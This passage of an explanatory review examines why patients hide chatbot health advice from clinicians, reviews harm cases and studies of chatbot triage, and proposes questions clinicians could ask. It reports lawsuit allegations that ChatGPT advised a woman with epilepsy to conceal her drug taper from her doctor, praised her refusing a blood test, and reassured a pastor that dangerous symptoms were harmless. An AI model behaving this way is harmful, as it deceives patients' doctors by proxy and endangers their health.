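When patients did not tell their doctors about supplements, the most common reason they gave was often that the doctor had not asked. Polish respondents who said "no" could tick as many reasons as they liked, and 87.9% ticked fear of a negative reaction from the physician, while 72.7% ticked reluctance to undermine the physician's authority. Only 30.4% said that the physician had not asked, 29.2% had not thought it important, and 16.4% said there was no time. The pattern was almost the same among people who had never given up a visit because of AI. In Jou and Johnson's American data on complementary medicine, by contrast, 57% said the physician had not asked, and only about 3% expected discouragement.

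If that contrast is real, simply asking will achieve less with chatbots than with supplements. Asking helps most when a patient is willing to talk and only needs a prompt, whereas a frightened patient can just say no. In the Polish data, only 52 of the 428 people who answered "no" did not tick fear, so at least 78 of the 130 who said the physician had not asked were also afraid. At most 52 people, or 12%, could have kept quiet because they were not asked, without also being afraid.

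The contrast may partly reflect what was on the two lists. The tick-list format cannot produce it alone, because the American survey also used a list and allowed several answers. Wójcik and colleagues offered five named reasons, two of them about the doctor's feelings, and respondents ticked an average of 2.4. No option covered not having thought to mention it, a reason given by many of the supplement users Guzman and colleagues interviewed. A Polish respondent in that position had to choose "not important", "did not ask" or "other", which 4% chose. The Polish wording was also broader, since being afraid of a negative reaction can mean anything from dread to mild awkwardness, while expecting discouragement is fairly specific. The order of the options never varied, but it is less likely to explain the contrast, because "not important" came first and got 29% while the authority option came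 fifth and got 73%.

Zocdoc reports that 77% of Generation Z patients, the youngest adults, have hidden AI use or would, about twice the rate of older generations. The Polish sample, which is two thirds under 45, may therefore include a disproportionate number of patients who are nervous about telling their doctors. Among Japanese outpatients who hadn't told their doctors about their supplements, fear was also a more common reason than not being asked, so patients in some countries may be wary of bringing any outside treatment or opinion to a doctor. A fair comparison would need to ask the same patients about both supplements and chatbots, which nobody seems to have done.

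The American figures for chatbots fall in between. In Zocdoc's survey, 39% worried that the doctor would judge them, 38% that the doctor would disapprove and 31% that the doctor would dismiss them. The company published no figure for patients whose doctor had not asked, so its survey cannot show whether that reason matters more than fear of the doctor's reaction. Still, patients in Poland, Türkiye and the United States all mention the doctor's reaction. Fear probably plays a larger part with chatbots than with supplements, though nobody yet knows how much larger.

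Patients' fear of disapproval has some basis. Zocdoc calls it "largely unfounded", because 77% of its providers felt positively about patients using AI and nearly four in five wanted to hear about it. Other doctors are less keen. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, found that 40.5% agreed that AI tools are good for the relationship between physician and patient, while 29.2% disagreed. In the Saudi survey, about 129 of the 383 had told a professional. A little over half of them said they heard no comment, 28% said they were warned against using AI, and 19% said they were encouraged. A warning can be kindly meant and good advice, so it is not the same as the hostility patients fear.

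One Polish result suggests that asking may work despite the fear, or even because of it. Of all 1,044 respondents, 71.8% thought physicians should ask patients whether they had used AI before a visit, and only 12% thought they should not. A doctor who raises the subject shows patients that they can discuss it. Wójcik and colleagues propose testing routine questions that treat AI use as normal, and much will depend on the wording. However, approving of a question is weak evidence that someone would answer it honestly, and 164 of the respondents had not reported using AI for health.

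### A substance and a source of information

A herbal supplement can interfere with a prescription drug whatever prompted the patient to take it, but chatbot advice does nothing until the patient acts on it, and the clinician most needs to know about that act. A woman who says she has stopped her blood pressure tablets, without mentioning ChatGPT, has told her doctor the important part, yet she would have to answer "no" on the Polish form. A man who has also stopped his tablets but mentions only that he looked something up on ChatGPT would answer "yes". None of the surveys measures disclosure of followed advice separately from disclosure of chatbot use, so some of the non-disclosure they count does no harm.

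Supplement use and chatbot advice also overlap. A good question about supplements would identify some of the 217 Poles who changed their diet or supplements because of AI, even without a question about chatbots. But it would miss people who stopped taking or eating something, because they have no product to report.

Chatbot advice can also contradict the doctor, which a vitamin rarely does. Among the ChatGPT users whom Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues surveyed, 39% had used it to clarify or check what a health professional had told them, and 19% because they disagreed with one. In the survey by Raynes and Maese, 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored. For these patients, mentioning the chatbot means admitting that they checked up on the doctor, which would explain why so many Poles chose the option about authority.

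Some patients hide chatbot advice because the symptom they asked about embarrasses them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, which is more than half of those who use chatbots for health. It is hard for a patient who asked about impotence or drinking to mention the conversation without revealing its subject, and a friendly attitude to AI will not remove that embarrassment.

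### What patients did with web searches

A chatbot is more like a search engine than a herb, and patients were looking things up online long before ChatGPT. In their 2017 review, *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Tan and Goonawardene concluded that searching can improve the relationship, depending on whether patients discuss what they find and how well they and the doctor already get on. Wójcik and colleagues cite more recent research in which patients sought information online without discussing it with physicians. They add that how directly patients share such information depends on their health literacy, how well they think they communicate, and their relationship with the doctor. Patients' silence about outside information therefore predates chatbots, and some of their fear of mentioning it probably does too.

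Patients may be more willing to tell doctors about chatbot advice than about web searches, because doctors may mind it less. In Zocdoc's survey, 60% of providers would rather have patients consult AI than Google. But patients' own behaviour gives little sign of this. When Yun and Bickmore asked people in 2024 how they checked information from the internet, the most common answer was asking a health professional, though only 40 of 132 gave it. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 12 had checked the answer against any other source, a smaller share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some may still have mentioned an answer to a doctor without asking whether it was right. Thirty of the 63 had followed a chatbot's advice, so if both answers refer to the same advice, at least 18 of those 30 acted on it without checking it with a clinician or anywhere else.

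## What harm can follow when the clinician does not know?

When a patient acts on a chatbot's advice without telling a clinician, the silence leads to harm only if the advice was bad or misunderstood and a clinician who knew could have stepped in. Few published cases clearly fit that description. The best known, in which a man poisoned himself with a salt substitute, is weaker evidence for asking patients about chatbot advice than its fame suggests.

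### The man who gave up chloride

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He had no medical or psychiatric history and came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He reported taking no medicines or supplements. On admission, he did mention that he followed several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him.

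His physical examination was normal, but his blood chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108. Doctors check such a reading against the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate and is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36, or −21. A gap that far below zero suggests that the chloride reading is wrong, and the usual test reads too high when the blood contains a lot of bromide, which is chemically similar to chloride. The team ruled out aspirin-type drugs and high blood fats as other explanations. After talking to poison control, they concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause. His bromide level was eventually measured at 1,700 mg/L, about 230 times the top of the normal range, 7.3 mg/L.

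During the first day the patient became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. They gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic. He could explain what he had done only as he improved. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his table salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

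Eichenberger and colleagues had no transcript of what ChatGPT told the man, and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account plausible but cannot show what ChatGPT originally told him. They also suspect that the advice he had read about replacing chloride with bromide was meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* leaves out this doubt and states that the chatbot suggested he make the swap.

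### Would an earlier question have helped him?

Knowing about the chatbot advice would have changed little once the man was in the hospital. Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that the laboratory results did not point to bromism until the doctors learned of the exposure, but the case report gives the opposite order. Bromism was already the leading explanation before the man was well enough to mention bromide or ChatGPT. A truthful answer on arrival might have saved some hours of diagnosis, and perhaps some of the tests. He would still have needed the fluids and probably most of the three weeks in the hospital, and his belief that he was being poisoned made him a poor source of history.

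The better opportunity was during the three months before he fell ill. The case report mentions no medical visit in that time, and a man with no medical history may well not have had one. Even at a check-up, the standard question about medicines and supplements might have missed the bromide, since he was using it as table salt and may have thought of it as food, much as several of the Los Angeles patients thought of their vitamins. A question about changes to his diet would have been more likely to reveal it. Asking about chatbots might also have worked, but by his own account he got the idea from his reading and his college courses, and turned to ChatGPT when he was looking for a substitute. The case therefore supports asking patients what they have changed at least as strongly as it supports asking about ChatGPT.

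The parents of Sam Nelson, who was 19, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over his death in May 2026. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. According to the suit, he died in May 2025 from combining those drugs with alcohol. A clinician who took a good drug history could have learned about all three substances without asking about chatbots.

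### A medicine stopped in secret

Bowen Wan's case bears more directly on what clinicians ask, because she saw a doctor while following the advice. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their allegations, which no court has yet ruled on. Amazon had told Wan that it was eliminating her job, and she worried that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. On 16 January 2026 she allegedly began following a ChatGPT plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero over about 25 days.

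She had a doctor's appointment on 29 January, about halfway through the plan. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to disclose the taper. At some point she also declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT allegedly praised the decision. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies and no other cause is found.

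If the allegations are true, asking Wan whether she had used a chatbot might have achieved nothing, because she had apparently decided in advance to say nothing, unlike most supplement users who stay silent. Asking directly how much lamotrigine she was taking would at least have made her either tell the truth or lie. Her refusal of a blood test was also a clue, though patients refuse blood tests for many reasons.

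The US Food and Drug Administration's label for the drug calls for a reduction in stages over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week. The plan took 25 days, so its speed was not obviously the problem, although the suit alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). The larger problem was whether a woman with severe epilepsy should stop the drug at all. That was a question for her doctor, who could also have considered a different drug and told her what to do if her seizures got worse. Her seizures allegedly did get worse, and ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. A doctor who knew about the taper would probably have treated new seizures as a reason to reverse it.

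It is harder to establish whether the taper killed her. The lamotrigine in her blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a stated range of 3 to 14, so she had little of the drug left. But her epilepsy was already dangerous. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) that earlier drugs had stopped working and that she sometimes had several seizures a day even after trying others. Frequent seizures are the main known risk factor for this kind of death, so the taper could have raised her risk without anyone being able to prove that it caused her death.

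The evidence about what ChatGPT wrote is unusually good because New York Times reporters obtained her complete chat history from February 2023 until her death. They counted at least 158 times she raised concerns about tapering. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She was also an unusual user, averaging more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which republished the New York Times story. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash twice a year is in a very different position. OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that was no longer available. The suit blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI says it retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

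### Care that came late

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, survived and filed his own suit on 22 July 2026. This account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). His lawyers wrote it and chose messages that help his case. Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed him. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first mostly for geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, ChatGPT's reply included advice on when to seek medical attention. His lawyers say such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

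In June 2025 he had a dizzy spell so severe that he had to stop preaching in the middle of a service. An emergency crew examined him and thought his condition was stable. He took leave and spent most of the following weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT told him he was doing the right thing and diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control blood pressure and heart rate. It also suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had called this "not something dangerous".

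The complaint contains two explanations of how the advice hurt him. His hospital doctors thought the clots had formed because he had moved so little, which would make the advice to stay in the recliner part of the cause. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, some of the clots may have formed before he began staying in the recliner, and the harm came from going weeks without being examined. Both explanations could be true, but neither is established. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

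Routine inquiry seems to have had few chances to help here. The emergency crew could have asked in June, though at that point he had hardly begun to follow the advice. The complaint also describes ChatGPT advising him on prescription drugs, including an antidepressant, so somebody was presumably prescribing for him and might have asked. But he was staying away from doctors, and those around him could see it. People in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. Questions asked at appointments cannot reach a patient who avoids them. This limits how much asking can do about delayed care in general, because the delay has already happened by the time the patient arrives.

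Asking after a patient has been harmed can still protect them from the chatbot's next piece of advice. Winters told hospital staff that ChatGPT had been his main source of medical answers. His occupational therapists recorded this and stressed that he should consult reputable sources. According to the complaint, on the day after the embolism ChatGPT was already encouraging him to recover at home and avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended.

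### Words the chatbot supplied

A chatbot can also affect care by changing what the patient tells the doctor. Before Wan began her taper, she had asked ChatGPT about antidepressants because she feared her medication was slowing her thinking. 凤凰网 reports that she had it compare drugs and doses and help draft a request to her doctor for a change. The doctor agreed to adjust the prescription but thought the dose she proposed was too low to work. In this case the process worked as it should, because a specialist judged the request on its merits and corrected the dose.

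A patient's history is harder to check than a request. Suppose a woman feels tired and dizzy, asks a chatbot, and recognises herself in its list of symptoms for some disorder. When she later describes her illness, she may leave out what did not fit and stress what did. A doctor who does not know about the chatbot will hear a textbook description and treat it as independent evidence for the diagnosis, although the chatbot's suggestion shaped it. Winters arrived at the hospital with such a ready-made diagnosis, and a doctor rejected it in the notes: "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". In the same note, the doctor attributed the idea to the internet without naming ChatGPT.

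No published case seems to show a patient injured in this way, but that is weak reassurance, because a doctor misled by a chatbot's wording would rarely find out. Some of the Turkish cancer patients had passed on chatbot information without naming its source, so this does happen. However, a patient who has organised her symptoms with a chatbot's help may sometimes give a clearer history than she would have managed alone.

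### How good is the advice in ordinary hands?

These stories all involve advice that went wrong, so they don't show how often it does. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some people used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they would normally use.

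| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important details when they described the case. In other conversations, the model's answers included the right condition among several others, but the user failed to pick it out.

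The second column matters more for harm than the first, where the drop of some 60 percentage points has attracted most of the attention. A man with chest pain who calls an ambulance is safe even if he is wrong about which disease he has. The drop in the second column was only about 12 points, largely because the models did not do very well on that measure even on their own. The control group, many of whom presumably used a search engine, made about as many bad decisions as people with a chatbot. On this evidence, chatbots were neither safer nor more dangerous than what patients did before.

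Two things limit how far these results apply today. The participants only imagined being ill, and people who are ill have more to tell a chatbot and more reason to read its answer carefully. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024 and now well behind the models people use. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main reason participants failed to name the condition. A better chatbot would help most by asking for the missing details and giving one clear recommendation.

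OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recommended immediate care for classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent when a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms.

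This result is worrying, and it came from cases in which clinicians had included the relevant facts, which people in Bean and colleagues' study struggled to provide. But researchers chose these cases to test the product's limits, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it gets real emergencies wrong. A person with ketoacidosis who feels worse by the hour may also go to hospital whatever the chatbot recommends. OpenAI can change the model at any time, so a result from early 2026 may already be out of date. The study is strong evidence that a product built for health questions can still give dangerous reassurance, but much weaker evidence about how many people have received it.

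### How often does harm happen?

Nobody has measured how often users are harmed, and the rate can't be estimated from public cases. Journals publish case reports because the cases are unusual. Bromism once accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions but is now rare, so the Seattle man's case might have been published even if ChatGPT had not been involved. Lawyers choose cases with severe injuries and damaging transcripts. A woman whose blood pressure stays high for a year because she halved her tablets will interest neither journals nor lawyers. Harm of that kind could easily be more common than poisoning, since dozens of the Polish respondents had stopped a medicine because of AI.

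West Health-Gallup projects that 14 million Americans a month skip a visit because of AI, though that figure is probably high. If one in 10,000 of those decisions delayed the diagnosis of something serious, about 1,400 people a month would be affected. If the rate were one in ten million, one or two people would be. The handful of known lawsuits is compatible with either rate, so it does not show whether delayed care is a public health problem or a series of isolated tragedies.

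If a patient stops a drug or delays seeking care on a chatbot's advice and doesn't mention it, his record will show only that he didn't take his medicine or came in late. His clinicians may treat the harm correctly without learning that the advice led to it. This is a reason to expect that known cases of harm from chatbot advice understate the total, though we can't tell from this by how much.

The benefits are at least as hard to see. Someone who went to hospital with a stroke because a chatbot told her to will appear in the records as a patient who arrived in time, and her case is unlikely to be published. The Polish respondents who booked a visit sooner because of AI may have been healthy but worried, though some probably had something that needed attention. The harm also depends on what the patient would have done without the chatbot. Winters had spent countless hours researching his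 symptoms online before he ever used ChatGPT, and the man with bromism had started from his own reading about salt.

Case reports and lawsuits establish that the harm is possible and show in detail how it happens. A surviving transcript, such as Wan's, can also show how a person moved over weeks from a reasonable question to a dangerous plan, which no survey can do. But all of this evidence is about older models. The Seattle man used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and the Wan and Winters suits both concern GPT-4o. After the bromism report appeared, OpenAI pointed reporters to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Those terms offer little protection, because many people use chatbots for diagnosis and treatment anyway.

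## Which questions get patients to tell?

Many patients don't mention the supplements they take because nobody asks. When researchers did ask, a general question identified only some of the users, because patients have to recognise that the question covers what they take. Several studies have measured how much the wording of questions matters for supplements and medicines. For chatbots, there are only suggestions from experts, nearly all of them in mental health care.

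### How wording changed the answers about supplements

Ben-Arye, Halabi and colleagues (2014), in *Asking patients the right questions about herbal and dietary supplements*, questioned 691 hospital patients in Israel and found that 359 had used supplements in the previous year. Only 168 of the 359 (46.8%) reported this when asked a standard question about supplements. The other 191 reported it only after the researchers used more specific words.

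Questions that named common supplements had a disclosure rate of 50.6%, compared with 41.3% for questions that used words from folk medicine, such as infusions, teas and herbs picked in the garden. Patients who disclosed after the folk-medicine words were more likely to be non-Jewish (odds ratio 3.57, 95% confidence interval 1.70 to 7.50), to live in rural areas and to have less education. A woman who drinks sage tea for her stomach can truthfully deny taking a dietary supplement if she thinks the phrase means something sold in a pharmacy. Ben-Arye and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients whether they use "any natural, folk, traditional, grandma remedies", garden herbs, infusions or herbal teas to improve their health.

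The figures don't show how well that question would work on its own. All 191 patients had already answered one question about supplements, so a second chance to think may have helped as much as the new wording did.

The gap was much wider in Aberdeen. *Asking the Right Question* (McLay, Pallivalappila and colleagues, 2016) reports on an anonymous questionnaire given to 889 women there who were pregnant or had just given birth. When asked in general terms about herbal products, 38 women (4.3%) said they had used some in the past three months. When the same questionnaire later listed 40 products by name, 350 (39%) ticked at least one. McLay and colleagues suggest that clinicians should use detailed checklists too.

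That ninefold increase is less impressive than it looks. Among the 312 women who first said no and then ticked a product, 126 had used raspberry tea or capsules, 89 ginger and 70 cranberry. A doctor who never heard about the ginger would usually have missed little. But two of the women had used aconite, a poisonous plant, and one had used kava, which can damage the liver. A long list of product names helps find these rare cases, but someone has to sort them from the many answers about products like ginger.

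The cleanest comparison is about ordinary medicines. Gama, Correia and Lunet (2009), in *Effect of questionnaire structure on recall of drug utilization*, randomly assigned 32 classes at a university in Mozambique (509 students) to one of two questionnaires. The long version had a separate question for each of twelve kinds of medicine, such as painkillers or antibiotics, and one more for anything else. The short version had one open question, preceded by the same examples.

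Both versions began with the same yes-or-no question, and 67.4% of each group had taken some medicine in the past month. Among those who had, 66.2% of students given the long version listed two or more medicines, compared with 43.0% of those given the short one. Reported antibiotic use was 14.6% with the long version and 6.9% with the short one, and reported antacid use was 8.6% and 3.6%. The versions gave similar results for asthma drugs, contraceptives and malaria treatment, probably because people rarely forget those.

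The short version contained the same examples, so the examples alone did not help students remember as well as separate questions did. The finding comes from young people filling in a form for researchers, so it may not fully apply to an elderly patient talking to a doctor. Gama and colleagues expected a larger difference among older or less educated people but did not test that.

Clinicians can also ask patients to bring in everything they take, which avoids the problem of names. This would help less with chatbot advice. Patients would bring in a new herb, and a bottle that is too full might show that someone has stopped taking their tablets, but a patient who cancelled a scan or gave up a food would have nothing to bring.

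### Training clinicians to ask

Good wording doesn't help if clinicians don't ask the question, and teaching them about the subject seems to do little to get them to ask. Kemper, Gardiner and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized controlled trial comparing four strategies for delivering e-curriculum*, enrolled 1,267 physicians, nurses, pharmacists, nutritionists and trainees in an online course on herbs and supplements. Among the 780 who finished, average scores on a knowledge test rose from 67% to 89%. Their average score on a 10-point scale that mostly measured how often they discussed supplements with patients rose only from 1.67 to 2.0.

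The trial compared four ways of delivering the course, with no untrained group, and all four worked about equally well. The participants had also chosen the course and reported on their own behaviour, which would both tend to make the results look better. Scores for talking to patients still barely moved, which suggests that a course on how chatbots work would not, by itself, lead many clinicians to ask about them. A fixed question in the history template might do more, since clinicians wouldn't have to remember to ask.

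### What experts suggest asking about chatbots

No one appears to have tested a question that clinicians could use to find out about chatbot advice. Researchers have written questionnaires to measure how people use ChatGPT, but answering a survey is different from telling one's own doctor. Hutnyan lists many questions for future research, including who uses chatbots, why, and how this affects doctors and patients, but not how to ask patients about it.

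The best-known suggestion comes from Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, a JAMA Psychiatry article about people who turn to AI for mental health help. Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, gave sample wording to NPR for the story *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*. The therapist first presents the behaviour as normal by mentioning that "a lot of people" now turn to ChatGPT and similar tools when they want emotional support, then asks whether the patient has tried it. If so, the therapist asks what the patient found helpful and whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems. The therapist can also offer to explain risks, such as what companies do with private conversations.

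The opening remark should make it easier to say yes, because the patient learns that the answer won't surprise anyone. Asking first about what helped shows that the therapist isn't looking for a mistake. This approach addresses the fear of disapproval that many Polish chatbot users reported. But nobody has compared it with a blunt question, and some patients might take "a lot of people" as a recommendation.

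It also lacks a question about what the patient did with the advice. A man could say that ChatGPT explained his blood pressure tablets well and that nothing about it was unhelpful, without mentioning that he had stopped taking them.

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes 28 questions for mental health interviews in five groups: which AI tools patients use and what they share with them, why they use them, how attached they are, whether AI has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects daily life. The question closest to asking about followed advice is in the fourth group: "What role, if any, has AI played in decisions about your treatment or medications?" Another is about how AI has influenced decisions about seeking professional help.

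These are good questions because they are specific and don't presume that AI did harm. However, Hudon and colleagues based the framework on their own reading of the literature, without a formal process involving other clinicians or patients, and they say it has not been validated. They don't intend clinicians to ask every patient all of the questions. They also say that no standard approach has yet become part of routine psychiatric assessment.

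Experts disagree about whether clinicians need new skills for these conversations. Saba and Weeks, quoted in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), argue that clinicians already have the skills. Torous, in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, is less confident. His team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center sent over 100 mental health clinicians a short case about a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The man has stopped going to support groups that had helped him, and he spends several hours a night talking to a chatbot that he says "understands me better than anyone".

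Most of the clinicians responded with curiosity, but many did not ask how much he used the chatbot or when. Torous gives no percentages, and answering a written case is easier than talking to a patient, so this is modest evidence. Still, it suggests that both sides are partly right, because the clinicians had the right manner but didn't know what to ask about. Torous recommends asking which chatbot the patient uses, how often and for how long, what they discuss, what the patient gets from it, and whether it is replacing something that helped.

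### Why "do you use AI?" is a poor question

A patient asked "Do you use AI?" has to decide what counts as AI and as using it. Some people will think of a program they use at work, and others will leave out the AI summary above their search results. Even if the clinician adds "for your health", the question covers everything from looking up a vitamin to planning how to come off a drug.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimates depend on definitions. Published figures on AI and mental health had seemed impossible to reconcile. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages in a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The researchers took 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from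 a public collection, had a language model score each for mental health content, and counted them under two definitions.

| Definition | What a conversation needed | Conversations that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | A real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem | 1,317 | 0.21% |
| Expansive | Any mental health content, even in passing | 30,394 | 4.90% |

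The 23-fold gap comes entirely from the definition, since the conversations and the scoring were the same. The percentages are rough, because in a check of 370 conversations, human reviewers judged that a third of those the model had labelled as mental health were not. The two reviewers disagreed about 22 of the 370, even with the full text in front of them. A patient answering a yes-or-no question from memory of months of chats will classify them less reliably.

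epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for clinicians, points out that a patient who says they "talk to AI" may mean anything from venting to disclosing a crisis. Physical health has the same problem. In the West Health-Gallup survey, people seem to have remembered more of their AI use when the questions named a symptom or a medicine, much as the students in Mozambique did.

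McBain and colleagues avoided much of the ambiguity in their survey of young Americans about mental health and chatbots. They first named five products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI, and asked whether respondents had ever used such a chatbot. They then asked about seeking advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, deliberately using those words instead of the names of diagnoses. A clinician can also name a product and a situation, as in "Have you asked ChatGPT or anything like it about your headaches?"

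### Asking about the source or the action

Clinicians may do better not to begin by asking about chatbots, however well they word the question. They can ask about the source ("Did you ask a chatbot?") or about the action ("What have you started, stopped or changed, and what led you to do that?"). Each question will miss patients whom the other would identify.

The question about the source is quick, and patients may expect it, since most of the Polish respondents thought physicians should ask. But it puts the awkward part first. A patient who fears a bad reaction can say no, and may then feel he has to keep quiet about the change too, to avoid exposing the lie. The question also misses people who don't know they read an AI answer and people whose relatives asked the chatbot for them.

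If only about half of users follow anything a chatbot suggests, about half of the patients who truthfully say they use one will have followed none of its advice.

Asking patients what they have done or stopped doing directly addresses what affects their care. A patient who has stopped an anticoagulant needs the same urgent attention whether ChatGPT, a neighbour or a leaflet persuaded him. He can also answer without admitting that he checked up on his doctor. In Torous's case, the man first says that he has stopped going to his support group, and the chatbot comes up only on further discussion. The case is a teaching example, but patients may well find it easier to talk about the action first.

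Its main weakness is that people don't always think of what they did as a change in treatment. The man who poisoned himself with bromide was using it in place of table salt. Patients are especially likely to overlook things they did not do, such as a blood test they turned down or an appointment they never made. The question also misses advice patients have not yet acted on. A woman who plans to come off her epilepsy drug next week can truthfully say she has changed nothing.

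It also doesn't reveal whether a chatbot has influenced how a patient describes her symptoms, which can mislead a doctor even if the patient has changed nothing. And if she doesn't name the source, the clinician can correct the advice but won't know that she may ask the same chatbot again.

It is therefore better to ask about actions first and then about the source of the advice. If there is time for only one question, it should be about actions, because a clinician who learns that a patient has stopped a drug can protect him without knowing why he stopped. Knowing only that he uses ChatGPT gives the clinician almost nothing to act on. Hudon and colleagues similarly consider "uses ChatGPT" of little clinical use in medical notes.

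### A set of questions, still untested

The following questions combine the two approaches. No clinic or researcher has tested them, and the evidence for each part comes from other settings.

1. "Since your last visit, have you started, stopped or changed the dose of any medicine, including ones you buy yourself?"
2. "Have you changed what you eat or drink, or taken any vitamins, herbs or teas for your health?"
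3. "Have you put off or turned down an appointment, a test or a treatment?"
4. After any yes: "What led you to do that?"
5. "A lot of people now ask ChatGPT or Gemini about their health, or read the AI answer at the top of a Google search. Have you done that about anything we're dealing with today?"
6. After a yes to the fifth question: "What was helpful, and what wasn't? Is there anything it suggested that you're thinking of doing?"

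The first three questions cover medicines, diet and care separately because Gama and colleagues got fuller answers that way than from one open question with examples. The first two cover the changes that the Polish respondents reported making because of AI. Asking about the period since the last visit is a compromise, because people forget more over longer periods but have less to report over shorter ones. New patients would need a fixed period, such as three months.

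The question includes "herbs or teas" because Ben-Arye and colleagues found that many patients don't recognise what they take under the word "supplement". The wording would have to be different in another community, because those patients' answers varied with religion, education and where they lived. The question also includes "what you eat or drink" to catch cases like the bromide poisoning, though this will also bring up a lot of harmless dieting.

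The third question has the least evidence because supplement researchers had no reason to ask about things patients had not done. Surveys show that some people skip visits because of AI, and Bowen Wan allegedly turned down a blood test during her taper. But a patient who has put off a visit may resent the question, so the tone matters.

Patients can answer "What led you to do that?" by naming a chatbot, a friend or a side effect. They will often name a side effect, which the clinician needs to know about anyway. The fifth question is there because some patients will leave out the chatbot, as several of the Turkish cancer patients did with their doctors. Its wording presents the behaviour as normal, following Saba and Weeks, and names products, as McBain and colleagues did in their survey of young people. Limiting it to the problems at hand should reduce answers about recipes and homework.

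The last question combines Saba and Weeks's two questions, what helped and what did not, with one about the patient's plans. Plans are the most useful thing for a clinician to learn about, because the patient has not acted on them yet.

A patient with nothing to report would answer four questions, and the first two overlap with the usual questions about medicines. A clinic could test the set much as Gama and colleagues tested their questionnaires, by using it on randomly chosen days and its normal history-taking on the others. A researcher could interview patients after the visit to find out what they had left out. Without these interviews, few disclosures could mean either that the questions failed or that patients had little to tell.

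### Doctor, nurse, pharmacist or form

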